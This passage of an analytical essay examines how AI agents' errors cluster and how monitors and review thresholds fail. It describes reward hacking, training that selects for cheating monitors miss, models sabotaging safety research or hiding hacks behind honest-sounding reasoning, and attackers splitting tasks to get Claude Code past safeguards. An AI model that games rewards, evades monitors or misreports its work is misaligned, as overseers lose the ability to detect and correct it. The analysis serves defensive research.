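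A calculation like the nuclear regulator's needs a list of accident sequences, a failure rate for each defence, and a system that stays the same long enough to measure. AI companies could supply the first two for some harms. Security engineers already know how a stolen password can lead to a deleted database, and tests can show how often a defence fails, as Anthropic's did for its permission classifier. For other harms, such as a slow loss of independent judgement, nobody can yet write down the sequence. Multiplying separate failure rates could also make the risk look much too small, because an AI agent, unlike a pump, sometimes looks for a way past the next safety system. Companies also replace their models every few months, so old failure rates may not apply to the new ones.

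A rougher method would be to record how many defences remained. Suppose one agent tries to open a forbidden website and a filter stops it, with two more barriers behind the filter. Another agent obtains a working administrator password and happens not to use it. Neither does any harm, but in the second case only the agent's own behaviour prevented it. A reviewer could rank the second event as far more serious without calculating a probability. By this standard, the message board that agents built before the July 2026 breach was already serious, because it had broken the isolation between them.

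The ranking will be wrong whenever a harmless-looking event could lead to an accident in a way nobody has thought of, so companies would still need to read some low-ranked events and investigate a few thoroughly. According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of this because they depend on voluntary reports and published information, and because an agent's written reasoning may be too sensitive to share.

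Other industries have had mixed results in persuading people to report near misses. US aviation's confidential system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim. They attribute this partly to NASA running the system, since NASA has no power to punish airlines. A similar scheme for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would readily join such a scheme, given how fiercely they compete.

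An AI developer, however, can study its own minor incidents more easily than the Texas City refinery could. A refinery learns about most near misses only if a worker reports them. A developer that keeps its agents' transcripts has a record of what they did, including events nobody thought worth reporting, and can search it again when an investigator identifies a new path to harm.

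## Are small failures by AI agents independent or linked?

A developer can search its transcripts for minor errors to work out how often its agents fail on average. The average does not show whether the failures are spread across many runs or concentrated in a few, so two groups of agents with the same failure rate can pose very different risks.

Suppose two fleets of AI agents each fail on 1% of steps on average, and every run has 100 steps. In the first fleet, failures are independent, so each step has a 1% chance of failing whatever happened before it. In the second, each step has a 10% chance of failing in one run out of ten, and no steps fail in the other nine.

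| Failures in a run | Share of runs if failures are independent | Share of runs if one run in ten has a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 90.0% |
| 1 to 4 | 63.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 9.8% |

Runs with at least five failures are about 28 times as common in the second fleet as in the first. Runs with at least ten make up 5.5% of the second fleet, compared with about one in 13 million if failures are independent. A severity gate that scores each step separately would treat the two fleets alike, because the same number of steps fail in each.

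Which fleet is more dangerous depends on how many failures it takes to do serious harm. If one failure is enough, for example by leaking a password, the independent fleet is worse, since 63% of its runs contain at least one. If it takes five failures in the same run, the linked fleet is far worse. The critics' argument about combination and escalation concerns harms that take several failures, and for these the links between failures can matter more than the average failure rate.

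A standard formula shows how strong the links have to be. For n steps with an average failure rate p, the variance of the number of failures, a measure of how widely it swings from run to run, is

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two steps, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance is 0.99 in the independent fleet and 9.9 in the linked one, although ρ is only about 0.09. In a larger group, an even weaker link has the same effect. Across a million steps, a correlation of 0.0001 multiplies the variance by about 100, so the total number of failures swings ten times as widely as it would if they were independent.

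Failures can cluster because they share a cause, such as a broken tool, or because one failure leads to the next. The counts in the table fit either explanation, but correcting an agent's first mistake prevents later ones only if the first mistake causes them.

### Errors that stay in an agent's context

A language model's context, the text it reads before producing each output, includes its own earlier outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes in that text cause further mistakes. Models were given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

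The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If a model's accuracy on each step stays at p, the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

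With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, a model's chance of making no errors would fall to 50% after 69 steps. The models Sinha and colleagues tested failed much sooner because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so a wrong total carried forward did not count as a new error.

To find the cause of the drop, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on the 100th turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was correct, probably because the text had become so long. It fell further as they added more errors. Harder questions or an unlucky start cannot explain this difference, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. They hypothesize that a model trained to predict the likely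 continuation of a text will continue a pattern of mistakes.

Using larger models did not solve the problem. Some with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on the 100th turn when the history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors. But the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Leading agents now generally reason before they act, so this kind of link is probably weaker in them than in most of the models Sinha and colleagues tested. The researchers also report the effect in more realistic tests, including web shopping, but their precise measurements come from adding numbers.

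An agent that reasons well can still rely on a false fact. In the addition task, one wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model does the remaining sums correctly. An agent that writes down the wrong customer number may then carry out twenty otherwise correct steps on the wrong account.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) studies failures like this in 596 agent runs in which nobody attacked or misled the agent. In one run, an agent looks up the addresses of three hotels in Miami. One lookup fails, but the agent reports that it found all three addresses, supplies one for that hotel anyway, and says it is directly on the beach. If the user then asks for a booking within walking distance of the sea, the agent could choose the wrong hotel without making another mistake.

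The benchmark contains 978 risky steps in 430 unsafe runs, or about 2.3 per run. This average does not measure how often errors occur together in practice, because the researchers created most of the unsafe runs by inserting one to three errors into safe ones.

Their results are more informative about whether a monitor could find the original error. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of real problems a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

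| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a complete run is unsafe | 80 | 91 |
| Find the risky steps, to within three steps | 59 | 90 |
| Find them and name the general type of failure | 46 | 82 |

In another test, Wang and colleagues cut off each unsafe run right after its first risky action and mixed these with partial runs that were safe. No model scored above 65 at identifying the unsafe runs, and the general-purpose models tended to label unsafe runs as safe. The two tests contained different proportions of safe runs, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but the lower scores are consistent with early errors looking ordinary until their consequences appear. If so, a monitor would be least likely to notice an error when correcting it could prevent the most harm.

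Three people reviewed every synthetic run, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. This removed the ambiguous runs, so everyday cases may be harder than the synthetic ones.

### Many copies of one model

When a company runs thousands of copies of one model, an instruction that confuses one copy will probably confuse many of the others. Many agents on the message board in July 2026 likewise struggled with the same kinds of tasks.

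Majority voting is a simple way to test whether copies of a model make the same mistakes. If five copies each answered a question correctly 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. In preliminary tests on the addition task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the length of the tasks a model could complete. Shared errors would explain this, although voting also fails when a model is wrong more often than right.

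Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
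| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

These percentages do not measure how often two models fail on the same question. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both will be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent, and on as many as 10% if they tend to miss the same ones. Kim and colleagues' main measure is calculated only on questions that both models got wrong, so it would be the same in either case. To estimate the risk to a fleet of agents, a developer would also need to know how often the failures coincide.

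A simulation of hiring in the same paper comes closer to this. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and independent. Part of this gap is harmless, because good judges should agree about who is unsuited to a job. But the gap also means that an applicant whom one model misjudges cannot rely on the next firm's model to correct the mistake.

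### Monitors with the agent's blind spots

A monitor that is also a language model may miss the errors an agent is most likely to make. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and its monitor catches 90% of errors in general. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, 0.1% of actions are wrong and go unnoticed. But if both models misunderstand the same things, the monitor might catch only 40% of this agent's errors, and 0.6% of actions would be wrong and go unnoticed. Testing the monitor on errors that researchers planted might still show a 90% catch rate, because those errors may not resemble the agent's own.

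Kim and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they used language models to mark other models' answers. They took the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong, which would be equivalent to a false alarm in a monitor.

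Using a monitor from another developer would probably remove only part of the overlap in errors. In the HuggingFace data, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer about seven percentage points more often than other pairs, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features. But models from different companies still agreed far more often than they would by chance. However, a monitor of agents often has information that a judge of multiple-choice answers lacks, such as a list of forbidden actions or the result of a command, and can use it to catch errors it would have made itself.

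Shared or systematic blind spots do more damage when a developer uses a monitor during training. Suppose a model gains one point for each dishonest shortcut the monitor misses and loses one point for each it flags. If the monitor misses 10% of shortcuts at random, the model loses 0.8 points per attempt on average and learns to avoid all of them. If the monitor misses the same 10% of shortcuts every time, those always earn a point, and the model learns to use them.

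*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes experiments in which the monitor makes systematic errors like these. Penalising flagged behaviour, or removing it from the training data, did not stop models from learning the unwanted behaviour. Sometimes the penalty taught them forms of it that the monitor could not detect. Cloud proposes confining what a model learns from flagged examples to a separate set of parameters, then deleting those parameters after training. This reduced or eliminated the behaviour in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method does not require a perfect monitor, which is useful if the monitor's errors are linked to the model's.

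### Habits that training reinforces

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If a minor shortcut earns slightly more reward than doing the task properly, later versions of the model will use it more often, and every copy will share that tendency.

Suppose a model uses a shortcut in 2% of its attempts. The shortcut succeeds 60% of the time and honest work 40% of the time. If each round of training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows by half each round. After ten rounds, the model uses the shortcut in 54% of its attempts. Each use is as minor as before, so a monitor that scores attempts individually is no more likely to flag any one of them.

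Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring this kind of pressure. The framework is meant to identify which pressures in training make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a simplified mathematical model, that more varied training makes an AI model more likely to base its actions on what will earn a reward. Training reinforces a habit of looking for the reward across all types of task, but reinforces a trick that works on one type only through that type. With enough variety, the general habit can come to dominate even if it was very rare at first. Seemingly unrelated failures in different products could then have a common cause in the AI model's training.

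Evidence that training strengthens such a habit is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of a model from later in its training sided more with the grader when satisfying the grader conflicted with satisfying another authority, such as the user. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had a different training history, so both results can be right, but the replication is evidence against the effect being a general result of reinforcement learning.

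A more serious possibility is that a small bad habit can lead to worse ones. The best-known evidence comes from a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises and partly replicates. The Anthropic researchers trained models on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by making a test report success when the code does not work. Models that learned to do this also misbehaved in situations unrelated to coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims.

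The same study found that telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely prevented it from leading to broader misalignment, although the models still hacked. Researchers call this inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny tested the finding on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told the model about ways to cheat. They then checked whether the model would misbehave in other settings, for example by framing a human colleague to expand its own role.

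| Training | Did the model learn to hack? | Misconduct in other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tests | Yes, in most runs | Rose as hacking began |
| Flawed tests, with instructions that hacking was acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never hacked |
| Tests without loopholes | No | No similar rise |
| Documents that described hacking favourably, then flawed tests | Yes, and faster | Rose the most |

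By the end of training, models that hacked under ordinary instructions did so about as often as models that had permission to hack, but only the first group became much worse in other situations. Counting minor violations would therefore not have distinguished the two groups. The difference seems to depend on whether a model understood hacking as a violation when it learned to do it.

The last row complicates that explanation. Those models approved of hacking when asked about it, even under pressure, yet they became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed the models' stated opinions without removing an older association between cheating and other bad behaviour. They studied one model and one set of tasks, and another AI model judged the misconduct.

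Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had less success reproducing the spread. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to hack, but overall rates of wider misconduct ranged from about 2% to 15% in the results they list. Most of that misconduct came from one or two tests. In one run, a model framed its colleague 71% of the time but gave misaligned answers to two sets of general questions only about 4% and 11% of the time. The largest model showed little increase in misconduct, and in one setting it behaved better after training than before.

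When Golechha and colleagues added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version, some models learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. These models showed less misconduct of other kinds, but a monitor that relied on their reasoning would have missed the hacking.

A bad habit does not always grow when a model learns from its own behaviour. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and then trained each new version on text written by the previous one. When the training simply imitated that text, the trait usually faded or stayed the same, and rarely became stronger. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned before reinforcement learning grew severely during it and carried over to unfamiliar kinds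 of task. We would expect this difference from the selection argument, because a reward can favour one trait over another, while imitation alone does not.

Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI in realistic situations, rewarding beneficial behaviour. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the training areas, and the gains persisted when testers tried to undo them. A developer could therefore use the same links to spread a correction.

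### Errors that agents correct

Defenders of severity gates can reply that even highly correlated errors may be harmless if the agent fixes them all. For example, an agent may run its code, read the error message and repair the fault, or notice a file in the wrong folder and move it back.

The studies of errors within runs largely do not test whether agents recover from their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task success ignores self-correction, which they consider promising where mistakes are easy to undo. Wang and colleagues examined finished transcripts, so they could not test whether an agent would have recovered. They also excluded ordinary bugs without serious consequences, which are probably the errors agents correct most easily.

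The speed of correction can decide whether errors die out or multiply. In an invented example, each uncorrected error adds one percentage point to the chance of a new error on every step. If the agent takes 20 steps on average to correct an error, each one causes 0.2 more, and the total that follows from a single original error, including that error, is

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

If correction takes 80 steps, each error causes 0.8 more on average, and the total rises to 5. If it takes 100 steps or more, each error causes at least one more on average before the agent corrects it, and the total keeps growing until the run ends. An agent that eventually corrects every error can still be unsafe if it corrects them too slowly.

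Correction also has limits that a simple success rate would not show. Some errors are irreversible. An agent is unlikely to correct an error it does not recognise, and another copy of the same model may not recognise it either. Correction within a run also does not stop a habit from spreading through training, because an agent that takes a forbidden shortcut, tidies up afterwards and completes the task still earns the reward.

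To measure the net effect, a developer would need a random sample of runs with a record of every error, including those the agent repaired. The record would show when each error began, when the agent corrected it and what damage remained. Reviewers should take this information from files, databases and message logs where possible, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent tells a user it has sent an email after the email tool reported a failure.

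With such a sample, the developer could estimate ρ for steps in the same run and for runs that share a model version, tool or type of task. These estimates would show how strongly failures cluster but not why, since a hard task can cause ten errors without any of them causing another.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. In an isolated test environment, the developer would make many copies of a run in which an error had just occurred. In half of the copies, someone would correct the error before the agent continued. In the other half, the agent would continue with the error in place and could correct it if it noticed. Any difference in the final damage would be the effect of leaving the error alone, net of the agents' own repairs.

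The experiment would need many copies if serious failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious failures from 1% to 2%, the developer would need about 2,300 copies in each half. That is few for a company whose agents complete tens of millions of runs a week, but the developer would have to repeat the experiment for different kinds of error and when it replaced the model.

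## How people and AI systems adapt to a known threshold

A developer that measures how its agents' errors cluster has to assume that a low score means the same thing from month to month. That assumption can fail once a threshold has consequences, because people and AI models may adapt to it. Items may pile up just below the threshold because people or models are gaming it, but a similar pattern can appear without any gaming.

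People and AI systems can split a risk into parts that each score below the threshold. Scores can also drift downward, because the people who would have to answer for a high score find reasons to lower it. If reviewers stop whatever scores high, they select for behaviour that scores low, which may then spread.

Suppose a monitor scores items from 0 to 100 and sends those at 60 or above to a person. In a normal month, 1,000 items score in the fifties and 800 in the sixties. Later, the monthly number in the sixties falls by more than half.

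| What happened | Items in the fifties | Items in the sixties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 |
| Someone splits 600 items in two | 2,200 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Staff lower the scores of 600 items | 1,600 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Reviewers remove 600 items | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Reviewers remove 600 items, and the rest multiply until the total recovers | 1,500 | 300 | 1,800 |

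A chart of scores would look almost the same whether staff had lowered 600 scores or the surviving items had multiplied. An investigator could distinguish the two by tracking the total number of items over time, or by having someone rescore a sample without seeing the original scores.

### The $10,000 cash report

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The threshold has not changed since the reporting system began in the 1970s (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Splitting a large deposit into two smaller ones is an obvious way to avoid the report, so the law has long had defences against it.

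Under the aggregation rule, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. A deposit of $6,000 in the morning and another of $5,000 in the afternoon therefore count as $11,000. Banks total deposits and withdrawals separately, and the count starts again the next business day.

Federal law makes it a crime, called structuring, to split transactions in order to evade the report. The law covers splitting that the daily total misses, and it applies even if the person earned the money legally. The maximum sentence is normally five years. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors also had to prove the person knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to evade the report.

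Banks must also report suspicious transactions above $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances. A series of deposits that seems designed to avoid the report required for larger transactions can qualify. This second check has a lower threshold and relies on someone's judgement of the pattern.

The general threshold was still $10,000 in mid-September 2026, but officials were pushing both to raise it and to lower it. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since the early 1970s, so the threshold now covers much smaller sums in real terms. In October 2025, senators introduced the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) to update the amount, and a similar bill passed a House committee in January. Its sponsor argues in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) that the threshold is outdated and covers huge numbers of common transactions. Treasury Secretary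 Scott Bessent has said the department is considering higher thresholds for banks and may consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

FinCEN's *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) lowered the threshold near the Mexican border. From March, it required certain money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and verify who was making them. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes a requirement with the same range that applied to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico in September. A lower threshold does not prevent people from splitting transactions, but they have to make about ten times as many to move the same sum unreported.

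### Contracts just below the limit

Court cases show that some people split deposits, but not how common this is. Public procurement offers better data because governments publish the value of each contract, including those below the limit.

In July 2006, the Czech Republic let officials choose which firms to invite to bid, provided that they invited at least five and expected the contract to cost less than a set limit, about $1 million for construction. Larger contracts still required more open procedures. Officials estimated the cost themselves, so they could often avoid an open auction by writing down a lower number.

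Economists call a pile-up of cases at a threshold bunching. To measure it, Palguta and Pertold (2015), in *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, had to estimate how many contracts would have been there without the rule. They sorted construction contracts into bins 250,000 Czech crowns wide (about $12,500) and counted the contracts in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins just below the limit, and used the curve to predict what those bins should have contained. The excess is

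b = (actual contracts − predicted contracts) / average predicted contracts per bin

For construction, the curve implied about 62 contracts per bin, or 186 across the three bins. The actual number was about 767, so the excess was 581 and b was about 9.4.

| Type of contract | Excess contracts below the limit | Excess as a multiple of a normal bin | Rise in the last bin below the limit after the reform |
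|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 156% |
| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | 113% |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 182% |

The total excess equalled about 11% of the contracts that officials awarded under the new procedure. Bunching was weaker for goods, probably because the proper price of a computer is easier to check than that of a consulting project or a bridge.

Comparing against the smooth curve may overstate the effect, because people like round numbers and might have valued many projects at just under a round limit anyway. Palguta and Pertold also compared the same bins before and after the reform, and the last column shows those increases, which are smaller but still large. They found no statistically significant bunching in 2005. Construction prices rose between 2007 and 2010 but the spike stayed at the limit, so it is unlikely that the government simply needed many projects of that size.

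The manipulated contracts also went to different firms. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) reports that the probability of a contract going to a firm with anonymous owners tripled. This is consistent with corruption but does not prove it, since some officials may only have wanted to avoid the paperwork of an auction.

### Splitting a contract or lowering its value

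*Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) tries to distinguish two ways of gaming a threshold in about 120,000 Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. In the paper's example, an official needs something worth $7,250, but contracts above $7,112 require a more complex auction. The official can write the value down to $6,900, which is called shifting, or buy it as two contracts of $4,000 each, which is called splitting. Only splitting is illegal in Colombia.

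Shifting moves contracts from just above the limit to just below it and leaves their number unchanged. Splitting increases the number of contracts, and the parts can fall far below the limit. Ivars and Olave Cruz estimated what would have happened without a limit by using the fact that the law sets different limits for agencies with different budgets. Two agencies with nearly the same budget can therefore face different limits, and the contracts of one show what the other might have done.

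At the lower of the two limits, the extra contracts below the limit equalled 60% of the comparison group's contracts in that range, and the missing contracts above it equalled 57%. This close match suggests that officials shifted contracts from above the limit to below it. At the higher limit, the figures were 27% and 48%. Officials seem to have abandoned some purchases they could not fit under that limit, although purchases split into parts that fell further below it could also explain some of the gap.

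The researchers also searched for splitting directly by looking for contracts of the same type from the same buyer within seven days, with similar durations and values within 30% of each other. They call this method naive because it misses officials who spread their purchases over the year or divide them unevenly. A company that used a similar rule to find split tasks in its AI agents' logs would have the same problem.

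Gaming a threshold is not always harmful. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Contracts bunched just below the amount at which stricter rules began, and several checks suggested that this was not because agencies were splitting larger purchases. When the government raised that amount from $100,000 to $150,000, agencies signed over 4,000 more contracts a year, so the old limit had discouraged some purchases as well as shrinking others. Contracts under the stricter rules also had more problems, such as delays and cost overruns. Carril estimates that the best threshold for the government would be $345,000.

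In Hungary, by contrast, Szucs (2017) found that officials who avoided auctions paid higher prices and chose less productive firms. The result seems to depend on who the officials are and what they want. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found manipulation in Italian public works in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones.

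AI companies could run the same tests on their own monitors. Suppose two similar teams had review thresholds of 50 and 60. If scores piled up at 49 in the first team and 59 in the second, that would be hard to explain except as a response to the thresholds. An automated monitor has no incentive to keep scores low, but people write its instructions, set its exceptions and often assign the final severity of an incident. OpenAI's new pause rule for severe alerts gives a team with a deadline a reason to rate the next alert slightly lower.

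### The 2025 espionage campaign

A well-documented case of splitting in AI came to light in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. The company has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

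The attackers gave Claude the work as small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, without the context that would have revealed their purpose. They also falsely claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

The attackers split up their requests and also gave a false explanation, so the case cannot show how much the splitting achieved by itself. In addition, the first safeguard to fail was Claude's own judgement about whether to help, and Anthropic does not say how its monitors scored the individual requests. Still, research confirms that split requests can escape checks that judge each request separately.

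Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. A slower or smaller campaign might have lasted longer. Anthropic then needed ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them.

### Selection without intent

The attackers wanted to avoid detection. Training can produce behaviour that avoids detection even if neither the developer nor the model wants that result.

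Suppose a model does its tasks honestly in 90% of attempts, uses an obvious shortcut in 9% and a subtle one in 1%. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.5. The obvious shortcut scores above the monitor's threshold, so the developer penalises it and its average reward is 0.1. The subtle shortcut scores below the threshold and earns 0.75, because it completes more tasks than honest work. If each round of training reinforces behaviour in proportion to its reward, the mix changes as follows.

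| Rounds of training | Honest work | Obvious shortcut | Subtle shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 92.2% | Almost 0 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 61% | Almost 0 | 39% |

Total cheating falls from 10% to about 3% at first but rises to 39% by the tenth round, when the monitor flags almost none of it. A developer who looked only at flags would see the problem disappear by the fifth round. Cheating can go undetected like this even if the model has no information about the monitor.

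The result holds only if the subtle shortcut earns more reward than honest work. If it earned 0.4 instead of 0.75, training would eliminate it too. A developer can therefore also reduce the problem by repairing tasks that reward shortcuts, even if the monitor never improves. This mechanism has appeared in Cloud's experiments, where penalties sometimes taught models undetectable misconduct.

Selection can also happen outside training. If a company tests ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the fewest flags, it favours versions that behave well, but also versions that misbehave in ways the monitor misses. Repeating this over several generations of models could make the monitor less useful, even if the company never used its scores as a reward.

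### Evidence of deliberate evasion

An agent deliberately evades a monitor when it acts differently because it expects the monitor to see what it does. A low score alone does not show deliberate evasion, because selection also produces low scores.

A developer could test for deliberate evasion by changing what an agent believes about the threshold without training it further. In an isolated test environment, the developer could give copies of the same model identical tasks, telling half of them that reviewers see everything scored 40 or above and the other half that reviewers see only scores of 60 or above. If selection alone had shaped the model's habits, the two groups should behave alike. If each group's misconduct moved to just below the threshold it had been told about, that would be strong evidence of deliberate evasion. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence against it, because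 a capable model might realise that it was in a test.

A model's written reasoning can help show that it is adapting to a monitor, particularly if the reasoning mentions the monitor before the model changes its plan. But the absence of such a statement proves little. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained described an honest attempt while they cheated. Training can also select for innocent-sounding reasoning, just as it can for low-scoring actions.

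The OpenAI model that worked around an approval system's blind spots comes closer to deliberate evasion than a model that keeps a rewarded habit. Before calling it deliberate, an outsider would still need to know whether the model reasoned about the approval system or repeated something that had worked in training. The two can also overlap, because training might reward a general habit of looking for gaps in supervision.

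### Secret and random thresholds

Hiding the threshold makes deliberate gaming harder, since people cannot aim just below a threshold they do not know. But staff who see which items go to review will gradually work out where it is, and the people who assign severity ratings usually have to know it. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers and regulators from judging whether the threshold is reasonable. It does not prevent selection for behavior that stays below the threshold, because rewards depend on the threshold whether or not anyone discloses it.

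A random threshold removes the safe spot just below the line. Suppose software picks a threshold between 40 and 80 for each item, with equal probability. An item that scores 59 would never reach a reviewer under a fixed threshold of 60, but now has an almost 48% chance of review. Splitting an item into parts also becomes riskier. If each of ten parts independently has a 5% chance of review, a reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing at least one, but may not recognise what it belongs to.

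A random threshold lengthens the review queue and misses some severe items. Suppose 10,000 items score between 40 and 60 and 1,000 score between 60 and 80, spread evenly within each range. A fixed threshold of 60 sends 1,000 items to reviewers. The random threshold sends about 3,250 but misses about 250 of the 1,000 higher-scoring items. A company can avoid those misses by keeping the fixed threshold and adding random checks below it.

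Randomising the threshold also helps only if the score is related to the harm. If a monitor gives a serious shortcut a score of 5, no threshold between 40 and 80 will catch it, and training will still favour it.

### Adding up by actor

The cash aggregation rule counters splitting by applying the threshold to a person's combined transactions instead of to each one. An AI company could similarly keep a running total of risk for each user, which would make it less useful to spread a harmful project over many conversations. The company would have to choose how long the total lasts. A daily reset is easy to run but misses activity spread over several days, while a total that never resets will eventually flag any busy user.

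It is harder to establish that two accounts belong to one actor. Suppose one in every 10,000 pairs of accounts has a common owner, and software recognises 95% of these pairs but also wrongly links 0.1% of the others. Only about 9% of its matches would be correct. It could combine the scores of relatives who share a computer or colleagues who share an office. Stricter matching would reduce these errors but miss more people who have several accounts.

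Better identification requires more personal data. Banks already check who their customers are, but one person can still act through several companies. A US register of company owners could have helped to connect those companies, but the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that American companies will no longer have to report their owners and that the Treasury will delete what they have already reported. The change spares millions of small business owners from reporting and reduces the data the government holds about them, but it also makes some links between companies harder to find.

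Lower thresholds have also met resistance. A federal appeals court upheld an injunction against a cash reporting order, according to the civil liberties project Papers, Please! in *9th Circuit upholds injunction against cash transaction reporting order* (2026). For an AI company, the equivalent of cash reports would be a lasting record of what each person asked, which could expose health problems or political views if it leaked.

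Inside a company, privacy is less of an obstacle, and software can label every agent run with its owner and model. But someone still has to decide what counts as one actor. More than a thousand OpenAI agents shared a message board in July 2026, and keeping a separate total for each agent would have counted each one as a separate actor.

### Penalties for splitting

A penalty for splitting can deter people even when a company or government detects only some cases, but imposing it requires evidence that the person meant to avoid the threshold. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday may be avoiding a report, or may take in about $9,000 a week. US tax investigators seized money from small businesses on suspicion of structuring until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. They now need probable cause to believe that the money came from an illegal source or that the owner was hiding another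 crime.

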